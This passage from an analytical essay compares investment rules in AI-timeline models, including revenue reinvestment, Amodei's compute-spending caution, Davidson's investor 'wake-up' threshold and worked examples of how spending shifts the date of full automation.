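If p is 0.6, the company can invest 2.5 times its own cash. If it also keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs, it invests an amount equal to its whole revenue, so s is 1. The formula leaves out any profit that the company expects but cannot promise to anyone. An investment that would return tenfold therefore gets no more money than one that would return twofold, if lenders can count on the same 60 cents per dollar invested in each.

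The remaining reason is that a wrong forecast can bankrupt a company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that, according to its stock-market filing, Anthropic has committed to years of payments for computing, while its customers can leave at any time. GATE's planner wastes some output if it overbuilds, but it cannot go bankrupt.

### The trillion-dollar order

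Amodei gave the fullest account of this reasoning in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more compute, given that Amodei expected what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years.

Amodei put the chance of reaching that level of AI within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch that it would take only a year or two. He was much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, or possibly as long as five. A cure found by an AI, for example, would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulators.

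Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring the annual rate to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, the company had to decide in early 2026 how much compute to have at the end of 2027. Matching the trend would have meant ordering $1 trillion of compute a year, and since such contracts run for about five years, the total commitment would have been about $5 trillion.

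Amodei said revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt the company, and that is the mildest shortfall he mentioned. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion.

A good profit margin would help with the $800 billion case but not with the others. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research. Revenue can fall a third short of that $150 billion before the company makes a loss. By the same ratio, a company that expects $1 trillion in revenue would order about $670 billion of compute, and with fivefold growth it would still go bankrupt. To survive that case, it can order no more than $250 billion a year. Amodei described the outcome as orders in the hundreds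 of billions, not trillions.

He accepted that Anthropic would run short of computing power if demand was very strong, and that is what happened. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Despite the title, this means they roughly tripled in three months. Customers ran into usage limits. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its 220,000 chips were to be available within the month.

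So Anthropic could make up part of the shortfall from too small an order within weeks by renting a rival's data centre, while an order of $1 trillion a year might have been impossible to undo. This supports Amodei's caution as a business decision. Renting is less reassuring for an AI timeline, because it adds nothing to the world's compute, and if every developer orders cautiously, there will be no spare data centre to rent.

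Bankruptcy is also less of a risk for some companies. Amazon planned capital expenditures of $200 billion for 2026, and Alphabet planned up to $185 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). These companies can cover losses from a mistaken investment with income from businesses that have little to do with AI, so a rule based only on AI sales describes them poorly.

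### Profitable models in a loss-making company

A company can lose money every year even though each of its models makes a profit. Amodei used round numbers to explain how. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But in that same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model. The company therefore takes in $4 billion, pays out $11 billion and loses $7 billion.

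The sums are invented but plausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for the largest current training runs and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025.

This company could not have trained the $10 billion model under strict reinvestment. It had $3 billion left after running costs, enough to triple its training budget but not to increase it tenfold. Investors have to supply the other $7 billion, and about $70 billion the year after if the budget grows tenfold again.

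Whether they should depends on γ. Amodei's example describes a model the company has already sold, but investors are paying for the next one. With a tenfold budget and a fourfold gain in efficiency, effective compute rises 40-fold. If γ is 0.4, revenue rises 4.4 times, to $17.5 billion. If running costs stay at a quarter of revenue, the $10 billion model still earns about $3 billion over its life, a much poorer return than its predecessor's. The $100 billion model after it brings in $77 billion and loses money. Each model matches the first one's return only if γ is at least 0.62. A series of profitable models therefore doesn't prove that the next one will be profitable, and it isn't short-sighted for investors to want to see revenue before they pay for another tenfold increase.

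Amodei expects profits when growth in training budgets levels off, or when a company has underestimated demand. Companies order compute in advance, so higher sales leave less of it for research. Strong sales can therefore slow AI development in the short run, even though they pay for a larger budget later. The simple rule leaves out this effect because it treats a dollar of revenue as a dollar for better AI.

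By late 2026 Anthropic seemed to be in the situation he described. It was short of compute, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads the company's filing as evidence that revenue had overtaken compute costs.

### Patel's objection

Patel was not satisfied and said he would gladly pay for $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. The geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them. He also pointed to the $50 trillion that people earn in wages each year. He argued that Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest, given Amodei's own dates. Patel concluded that Anthropic was buying compute as if it thought trillions of dollars in value were ten years away.

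Amodei replied that the whole industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and that this was rising about threefold a year, which would make about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, he said, that came to several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, as Patel's argument required. His figures do give $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2029, but only $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion for 2028. He also assumed that companies will keep tripling the capacity they build each year, but an investment rule has to explain why they would.

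Patel is right that the technology's potential value would justify much more spending, but his way around slow customers does not solve the payment problem. A data centre's rent is due in 2028, and AI systems that spend that year on research or on founding companies may not have earned enough to pay it. Someone would have to lend them the shortfall, and a lender would do so only if it shared Amodei's beliefs about the technology and expected to be repaid.

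Amodei's argument explains why one company would not risk its existence, but not why investors would avoid that risk. When a developer fails, a new owner can run its data centres, so investors who hold shares in many companies could tolerate much more risk than any one chief executive. If they shared Amodei's beliefs, they would presumably offer better terms, such as contracts that let developers pay less when revenue is late. The shortage of such offers would therefore suggest that investors have doubts or that collecting payment is difficult.

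### When revenue also pays for better algorithms

The simple rule treats progress in efficiency as free, but AI companies pay for it out of the same budgets, so higher revenue should raise g_E as well as I. Two papers from 2026 work out the consequences.

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. They ask when growth in AI capabilities would speed up by itself, with no outside increase in inputs such as human researchers. In simplified form, their condition is

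core loop + spending loop + research-compute loop > 1

In the core loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better still. In the spending loop, more capable AI raises output, which funds more training compute and data, which make AI more capable. If we define output as AI revenue and ignore data, the strength of the spending loop is exactly γ. In the research-compute loop, output funds experiments and AI systems that do research.

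The paper estimates only the core loop. It leaves out the economic loops, partly for simplicity and partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower. Growth would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. Dividing 9% by 15% gives the core loop a strength of about 0.6.

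Adding them makes a large difference. With γ at 0.4, the core and spending loops already sum to 1 without research compute. A value of γ that gives only steady growth in the simple rule could therefore make growth accelerate. Both inputs are rough, and the condition shows whether growth would eventually speed up, but not when. Still, a modeller who holds g_E fixed probably understates how strongly spending responds to revenue.

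The result also depends on what output means. A company's revenue clearly responds to better AI, but there is little sign so far that the output of whole economies does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The general theory behind the condition comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the slowdown that occurs as new ideas get harder to find. World Commerce Review's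 *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account, states the condition in terms of money, saying that each dollar the economy puts into running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. In practice, some physical limit would constrain output before then. The six years start once AI does all software research, so the result is not a forecast of when that will happen. It does show that an economy can take off by reinvesting what it earns, without anyone planning for it.

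### Borrowing against sales that have not happened

AI companies spend well beyond their revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, acting on their expectations, fund more of the leading developers' budgets than current sales do. Whether this refutes a reinvestment rule depends on what those expectations are based on.

Under strict reinvestment, a company spends at most what it has left after running costs. If lenders add a fixed multiple of revenue, s can rise above 1. In Amodei's example, the company spends 2.5 times its revenue on training. This borrowing does not change the steady growth rate, which does not depend on s.

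Lenders may also lend against the revenue they expect in two years, assuming last year's growth rate continues. When revenue has been tripling, they lend against nine times current sales. If growth then jumps to tenfold, they lend against a hundred times current sales, so spending can rise about elevenfold relative to sales. This makes spending much more volatile, but it still depends only on sales figures.

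Investors use foresight when they respond to something that sales do not yet reflect. If researchers discovered tomorrow that full automation needs a tenth of the compute everyone had assumed, and no customer noticed, spending would not change under any of the arrangements above. GATE's planner would change its plans at once. A bank that lends against signed contracts for an existing model is relying on sales, while an investor who pays for a data centre because she expects future models to do work that no current model can do is using foresight, even if her forecast reaches only two years ahead.

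By this standard, Anthropic's orders combine foresight with a reinvestment rule. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue that orders $300 billion a year of compute for the end of 2027 is counting on models it has not trained. But it sets the amount by projecting its sales and working out which shortfall it could survive, and does not consider the value of full automation.

The distinction matters most if companies lose outside funding. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that they would then turn from research towards products that sell, such as customer-service agents. Anthropic's growth in 2026 counts against part of this, since it came largely from coding tools, which AI researchers also use. In Amodei's example, losing outside money cuts training budgets from 2.5 times revenue to 0.75 times. With γ at 0.4 and efficiency still improving fourfold a year, spending eventually falls to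 about an eighth of what it would have been, then grows 2.5 times a year again, a little over two years behind its former path. The delay would be longer if the cuts also slowed research on algorithms, and much longer if investors had been paying for something that revenue could never have supported.

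## Preset spending trends and thresholds

A modeller can also preset the path of AI spending without modelling investors' reasons. The modeller picks a growth rate, usually with a ceiling, and anyone who disagrees can change the numbers. *GATE* and the reinvestment rules both assume a theory of how companies and governments decide what to spend on AI, but nobody has a well-tested one. Epoch AI uses preset paths to forecast the training compute of future models. Its median scenario continues recent trends, including the trend in investment in the largest training run, and its aggressive and conservative scenarios mark what it considers plausible extremes.

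### Cotra's path and its ceiling

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computation needed for training and forecast when someone would pay for it. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes Cotra's best guess about spending, in which the cost of the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, roughly $200 billion. After that it grows by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy.

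Cotra also assumes that hardware and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, so the spending ceiling removes nearly a third of the growth in effective compute. Once spending reaches the ceiling, effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold, and a 10,000-fold increase takes about 15 years instead of 11.

In 2020 this ceiling was far away. Davidson expected the largest run in 2030 to cost about $4 billion, which he says is in line with Cotra's projections. If spending then doubles every two and a half years, it reaches $200 billion around 2044. This path doesn't depend on what AI can do or earn in the meantime.

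### Davidson's wake-up

The world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI when Davidson (2023) wrote *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and he believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions a year to output. He expected investment to grow faster once the people in charge of it "wake up" to that potential, so his Full Takeoff Model has one set of growth rates before the wake-up and another after it.

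In each time step, the model multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the efficiency of hardware and of software, which gives the run's effective compute. A curve converts this into the share of cognitive work that AI can do, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's best guess is 20% at 10^32 operations and 100% at 10^36. The model also checks whether the world has enough computing power to run AI in place of the people who now do those tasks. Investment switches to the faster rates when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive work, meaning that employers would find it profitable to reorganise the work and could do so within a year. The model then calculates output, research progress and the next round of budgets.

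These are Davidson's central growth rates:

| Spending on | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips worldwide | about 20% (to 2030) | 22% |
| The largest training run | about 75% to 2030, then in step with chips worldwide | 97% at first, then 22% |
| Hardware research | 4% | 17% |
| Software research | 20% | 25% |

(The rates are continuous, so 22% adds a quarter in a year and 97% multiplies spending by 2.6. The 20% and 75% follow from Davidson's rough guesses that, between 2022 and 2030, spending on chips would rise fivefold and spending on the largest run 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion.)

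The 22% is an estimate of how fast factories could expand, because Davidson assumes that after the wake-up, buyers will want more chips than manufacturers can make. He looked at the growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, at munitions production in the Second World War, and at how long a chip factory takes to build. These suggested growth of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, and he averaged the midpoints. Spending = min(W, R + X, P) therefore depends on how much investors want to spend (W) before the wake-up and on suppliers' capacity (P) afterwards, but never on investors' income (R).

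The largest training run can grow faster than the supply of chips because a company can devote a bigger share of the world's chips to it. Davidson assumes this share roughly doubles each year after the wake-up, which he calls a wild guess. (The summary describes a tripling, but the 72% growth rate printed beside it means a doubling.) In an extreme case, one company would buy most of NVIDIA's or TSMC's output for a year and train a model with 100 times as much computation as any before it. Companies would have less room for such a jump if they had already enlarged their runs by then.

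If the wake-up comes in 2030, when the largest run costs $4 billion and its share of the world's computing can still rise tenfold, the largest run would cost nearly $80 billion about three years later. On Cotra's path, it would cost about $9 billion at that point.

Davidson caps spending on chips at 10% of GWP a year. He starts from the 60% of GDP that goes to wages, because the economy might spend about as much on AI's work as it does on people's, then cuts this heavily to allow for AI's other costs and the chance that AI will be cheaper. He also assumes that one training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing in a year, such as 30% of it for four months. Together, these limits cap the largest run at 1% of GWP, or about $1 trillion, which is five times Cotra's ceiling. In his simulations, AI can typically do all cognitive work before training budgets reach this cap. For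 hardware research, the full report gives a ceiling of 3% of GWP, but the summary gives 1%.

The path is not entirely preset, because AI also speeds up the economy. Davidson adds any growth in GWP beyond the usual 3% to the growth in chip spending:

growth in chip spending = 22% + (growth in GWP − 3%)

In a simplified version of the model, AI adds more than 22 percentage points to the growth in chip spending only after it has automated about 45% of cognitive work. Until then, most of the growth comes from the rate that Davidson chose.

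### A switch in place of learning

Davidson suggests that the wake-up might happen because AI companies reinvest revenue from their products or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money. He doesn't model either in detail, so one number represents both a reinvestment rule and investors' foresight.

The threshold lets investors learn only once. Below 6%, evidence has no effect, so even a jump from 1% to 5% leaves the growth rates unchanged. At 6%, all investors are convinced at once, and none change their minds later. A real investor who gave full automation a one in ten chance might raise that to one in five after a good year and invest somewhat more, then cut back after a bad one. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* shows a range of possible years for the wake-up, but the range reflects uncertainty about the model's settings, and the growth rates still change only once in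 each simulation. Davidson himself calls the investment assumptions "hacky".

It is also hard to know when AI can automate 6% of cognitive work. By Davidson's rule of thumb, automating 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year, so 6% is worth about $3 trillion. In 2023 he judged that AI could automate less than 1%, because estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion and 1% would be worth about $500 billion. In the autumn of 2026, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the value of 1%. Yet four data-centre builders were by then spending at a rate of about $850 billion a year, much of it on AI. Either investors sharply increased their spending long before the threshold, or AI can automate far more than one would estimate from its sales.

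### What critics found in the settings

One critic read the model's code and found that the date of the wake-up depends on something that should have little to do with it. Users set T, the effective compute that AI needs to do all cognitive tasks, and G, the factor by which T exceeds the requirement for 20% of tasks. The code works out the requirements for easier tasks from the same two numbers. For the wake-up it comes to roughly this:

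compute for 20% of tasks = T / G

compute for 6% of tasks = T / G^1.33

If the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, and nothing else changes, T and G both rise by a factor of 1,000. The compute requirement for 20% automation stays the same, but the requirement for 6% falls to about a tenth of what it was. Making full automation harder therefore brings the model's investor wake-up forward by about two and a half years.

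The critic then rewrote the code to give the easy tasks their own requirements, and the date of the wake-up stopped changing. The original version gave an equally odd result under the opposite change, with the wake-up coming three years later if AI that can do 20% of tasks needs a clever trick but no more compute to do the rest. The critic did not claim that the new curve was more realistic, and there is little evidence for any particular curve below 20%. However, the results of a model with a spending threshold depend heavily on that part of the curve.

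Another reviewer questioned how much progress the extra research money would buy. Davidson's model raises research effort to the power 0.7, so doubling effort in a given year raises that year's progress by about 60%. The reviewer argued for a much lower exponent and tried 0.1, which cuts the gain to 7%. This delayed full automation by five years with Davidson's best guesses for everything else, and another reader found a delay of two or three years with more optimistic settings. GATE's exponent is 0.14, close to the reviewer's. A modeller who accepts a value that low should expect a wake-up to achieve little through research budgets and to have most of its effect through chips.

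### The AI Futures Project's compute path

The more recent *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has no wake-up. Its forecast starts from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It then adjusts the trend for changes in compute and research staff, and for the help that AI gives to researchers.

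These calculations use compute growth as an input. The forecasters do not expect compute to keep growing at its recent pace forever, and think there is a significant chance that growth will slow soon as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. They therefore treat limited investment as one of several reasons for a slowdown, and do not explain how investors decide.

The model does not use revenue. The forecasters give their separate revenue forecast some weight in their final judgement, but prefer not to rely on it because revenue trends change often and nobody knows what level of revenue would show that AI can do everything.

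The model also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, so success with AI does not lead to more compute. This matters less than it would in Davidson's model, since software accounts for most of the progress in most simulations, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, still adjusts for it by hand. The model gives a 43% chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best humans at nearly all cognitive work within three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, largely because AI could by then be speeding up hardware production and the whole economy.

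### When the trend breaks

With Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website that runs Davidson's model, visitors can enter their own settings and see what follows. They can also compare his growth rates with what has happened since. Together with cheaper computing, his figures imply that the computation in the largest training run would grow about 2.7-fold a year before the wake-up and 3.3-fold just after it. The actual figure in *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about fivefold. (If the run's share of the world's computing triples each year, as in Davidson's summary, growth after the wake-up is 4.7-fold, much closer to the actual rate.)

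A modeller can enter the faster rate, but has to decide whether the recent boom is part of the old trend or the wake-up itself, and the data fit both readings. If it is part of the old trend, the wake-up is still to come and could bring even faster growth. If it is the wake-up, growth in spending on the largest run will fall to about 22% a year once that run takes as large a share of the world's chips as it can.

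Spending ceilings are also guesses about investors. One forecaster who updated Davidson's model in 2025 slowed the growth of compute from that year onwards, because sustaining the earlier pace beyond 2030 would require leading companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars each. The forecaster thought this unlikely unless AI was already close to full automation. Amazon later planned $200 billion of capital expenditures for 2026 alone, though not all of that was for AI.

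Davidson's tests suggest that the exact growth rates may not matter much. He lists the seven settings that most affect how long AI takes to go from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating all of it. The compute needed for full automation ranks first, and the list includes no investment growth rates. But he would be surprised if chip spending grew by less than 10% or more than 40% after the wake-up, so his tests provide little evidence about what would happen if spending fell.

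In Davidson's model, more effective compute always brings more automation until AI can do everything, and spending after the wake-up does not depend on how far AI still has to go. If AI reached 6% automation and full automation then turned out to need a million times more compute, investors in the model would keep raising their budgets as before, although many people would expect spending to fall if returns disappointed. Under a reinvestment rule, weak sales would slow the growth in spending.

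A modeller can add a slump to a preset spending path and calculate how much it delays automation, but can't use the model to estimate how likely the slump is or how deep it would be. The model also can't predict how a policy change would affect spending. Someone who wants to know what a 20% tax on AI chips would do to timelines has to guess how much spending would fall and enter the guess as the new trend.

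## How far the investment rule moves the arrival date

Predicting how a chip tax or a slump would change a timeline requires estimating how many years a change in spending moves the arrival date. Comparing published models doesn't help much, because they differ in their assumptions about technology as well as in their investment rules. A small example can hold the technology fixed and change only the spending.

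### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose full automation becomes possible once the world buys 10,000 times as much effective compute in a year as it does today. Suppose also that spending starts at $0.4 trillion a year, and that each dollar buys four times as much effective compute as it did the year before, regardless of how much is spent.

If spending stays flat, efficiency has to supply the whole factor of 10,000. That takes ln(10,000) / ln(4), or 6.6 years. If spending doubles every year, effective compute grows eightfold instead of fourfold, and the wait falls to 4.4 years.

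| Spending | Years to full automation | Yearly spending at the end | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.6 | $0.4 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 5.1 | $3.2 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Grows 2 times a year | 4.4 | $8.6 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Grows 3 times a year | 3.7 | $23 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Jumps at once to $25 trillion | 3.7 | $25 trillion | $92 trillion |

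The jump, which copies the first-year spending of GATE's planner, brings the arrival date forward by less than three weeks compared with spending that triples every year, and it costs more than four times as much. This example counts only the final year's budget, so chips bought in the first year don't contribute. Counting all the compute bought since the start would widen the gap to about two months, which is still small because purchases grow so fast that the final year supplies most of the total.

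AI developers have been increasing their compute spending at close to the example's rate of tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of summaries from November 2026, reports that compute spending grew by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 a year at OpenAI. But Anthropic was still spending only about $40 billion a year. In the example, tripling raises worldwide spending to a fifth of today's output in under four years, and a trend in company budgets can't guarantee that spending will grow that far.

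A reinvestment rule falls between the extremes. In the simple version, where revenue rises with effective compute to the power γ, the wait is (1 − γ) times the wait with flat spending. That is 4.0 years if γ is 0.4 and 4.7 years if γ is 0.3. The wait with the planner's jump is four months to a year shorter than under the reinvestment rule. If the planner's budget then grew with an economy expanding by 20% a year, the wait would be 3.2 years, nine to seventeen months shorter than under reinvestment.

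### What a multiple of spending is worth

Let N be the required increase in effective compute and e the yearly multiple for efficiency (4 in the example, not the mathematical constant). With flat spending, full automation arrives after T years, when

e^T = N, so T = ln(N) / ln(e)

If spending is m times as high throughout, efficiency has less to supply:

m × e^T = N, so T = (ln(N) − ln(m)) / ln(e)

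The difference is ln(m) / ln(e) years, which does not depend on N. When efficiency quadruples every year, quadrupling the budget moves the arrival date one year earlier, and multiplying it by 16 moves the date two years earlier. Raising the budget from $0.4 trillion to $25 trillion multiplies it by 62.5, just under 4^3, so the date moves 3.0 years earlier.

The formula also works for cuts. Halving the budget delays arrival by half a year. A 20% tax on AI chips would delay it by about seven weeks if buyers kept their budgets and got a sixth fewer chips. The research wedge and investor uncertainty, which together cut GATE's first-year investment from 24% to about 15% of GWP, would delay it by only four months if investment stayed lower by the same proportion.

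A jump in investment brings the arrival date forward less when the starting budget is larger. AI capex is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Jumping from that level to $25 trillion brings the arrival date forward by 2.3 years.

Faster progress in efficiency shrinks the effect too:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Flat spending | Spending doubles every year | Jump to $25 trillion | Saved by the jump |
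|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 7.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 times | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 4 times | 6.6 years | 4.4 years | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 8 times | 4.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 13 times | 3.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

In the top row, the wait is long enough for the doubling budget to overtake the jump, passing $25 trillion and reaching $40 trillion by the end.

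### How fast efficiency is improving

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from how much less training compute models need each year to reach the same performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale, gives about 6 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

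The uncertainty is that wide because companies rarely publish training compute and these studies' estimates have to rely on assumptions about how performance, compute and time are related. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold.

Some figures fall outside this range, but they measure something else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better models made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to only 1.9 times a year, but the largest of these models used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of a leading training run. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly later models reach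 a level that others have already reached. Followers can train on a leader's outputs, which makes catching up much easier than getting there first.

In GATE, hardware improvements initially raise computing per dollar by 27.5% a year. Combined with algorithmic gains of 2.5 to 10 times a year, this makes a total gain of roughly 3 to 13 times a year. The jump to $25 trillion saves 3.8 years at the low end of that range and 1.6 years at the high end.

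The evidence from 2026 favours the upper half. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in AI capabilities, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to an independent group. If that applies to algorithms, a threefold yearly gain has become ninefold. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the AP report, discloses the redactions.

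*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. This figure is harder to use because it doesn't measure efficiency alone, and larger training runs may account for part of the change.

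### When someone has to pay for the research

In the example, algorithmic efficiency improves at the same rate whether the world spends $0.4 trillion or $25 trillion. But algorithmic progress also costs money, and Whitfill and colleagues model it as depending only on experimental compute.

A modified example shows how much this matters. Hardware still improves by 27.5% a year for free, but the growth rate of software efficiency S now depends on research effort R:

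growth rate of S = ln(3) × (R / S)^0.14

Both start at 1. R rises with total spending and hardware efficiency. The exponent for research spending, 0.14, comes from GATE. Dividing by S represents progress getting harder as the easy ideas run out. If research effort triples every year, software efficiency also triples every year, which matches the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Spending | Years, if software triples in efficiency every year regardless | Years, if research has to be paid for |
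|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Grows 2 times a year | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Grows 3 times a year | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Jumps at once to $25 trillion | 3.8 | 2.9 |

With paid research, the gap between the jump and flat spending grows from about three years to more than six. The jump also now leads to arrival about nine months earlier than yearly tripling does, because a better algorithm found in the first year is still useful in the third, when chips from the first year no longer contribute. Paid research is therefore the strongest reason to think a planner's early spending would matter.

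Flat spending may do even worse than this, because some algorithms deliver their main gains only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, and used scaling experiments to trace much of the rest to algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If training runs stopped growing, new algorithms of this kind would help less. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute, and a flat budget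 might then never lead to full automation.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects a much smaller effect. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the measured gain. In his made-up example, a gain of 3.3 times shrinks to 2.5 times when training compute stays fixed. With GATE's hardware figure added, this reduction would delay full automation under flat spending by about a year and a half.

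The gap would narrow if AI systems took over the research and could improve algorithms without many more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen. If it did, and efficiency grew 50-fold a year, the jump to $25 trillion would save just over one year.

### A higher requirement, scarce chips and weaker sales

Suppose full automation needs a thousand times more compute than in the first example, so that N is 10 million. Flat spending takes 11.6 years and the jump takes 8.6, still 3.0 years apart. Spending that triples every year would take only 6.5 years if it could keep growing, but by then it would be about $500 trillion a year, several times world output. If spending can't exceed $25 trillion a year, any budget that reaches that limit within 8.6 years achieves full automation at the same time as the planner's. A budget that doubles every year reaches the limit in six years,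 and a reinvestment rule with γ at 0.3 reaches it in seven. With a goal this distant, the gap between foresight and reinvestment therefore disappears in this example, though paid research would restore some of it.

If full automation needs only 100 times today's purchases, it arrives in four months if purchases jump immediately and in 2.2 years if they double every year. A planner's head start matters most when automation is already close. But the four-month figure assumes that the world could suddenly buy 62 times as many chips.

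Chip suppliers could not build as fast as the planner would spend, and this limit delays the planner's arrival date enough to close nearly all of the gap with the reinvestment rule, or all of it. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or 2.6-fold in dollars' worth of chips after removing GATE's 27.5% for better hardware. If suppliers cannot go faster, arrival takes 3.9 years under the planner in the first example and 4.0 under the reinvestment rule with γ at 0.4. With the 22% continuous growth that Davidson's 2023 model allows chipmakers after the wake-up, arrival takes 5.7 years under both, as it does under every other rule that would spend faster than suppliers can build, and it comes later only if investors are cautious.

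GATE's adjustment costs have a similar effect. With 55 times the money buying only 3.4 times the chips in the first year, the extra money is worth about eleven months, not the 2.9 years it would buy at constant prices. (Long lead times for factories and data centres also hold back a planner, unless the planner ordered early enough.)

A single company can also grow by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Going from half to all of it would be equivalent to six months of efficiency gains at a rate of fourfold a year. After that, these companies could grow only as fast as chip production.

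Weak sales slow spending under a reinvestment rule but don't affect the planner, so they widen the gap between the two arrival dates, whereas scarce chips narrow it. If spending triples each year for two years, reaches $3.6 trillion and then stops growing because customers aren't buying enough, full automation arrives after 5.1 years. That is sixteen months later than with continued tripling and about seventeen months later than with the planner's jump in spending. If sales collapsed and spending fell back to $0.4 trillion permanently, the arrival date would be the same as if the boom had never happened, except for the effect of any lasting discoveries the boom had paid for.

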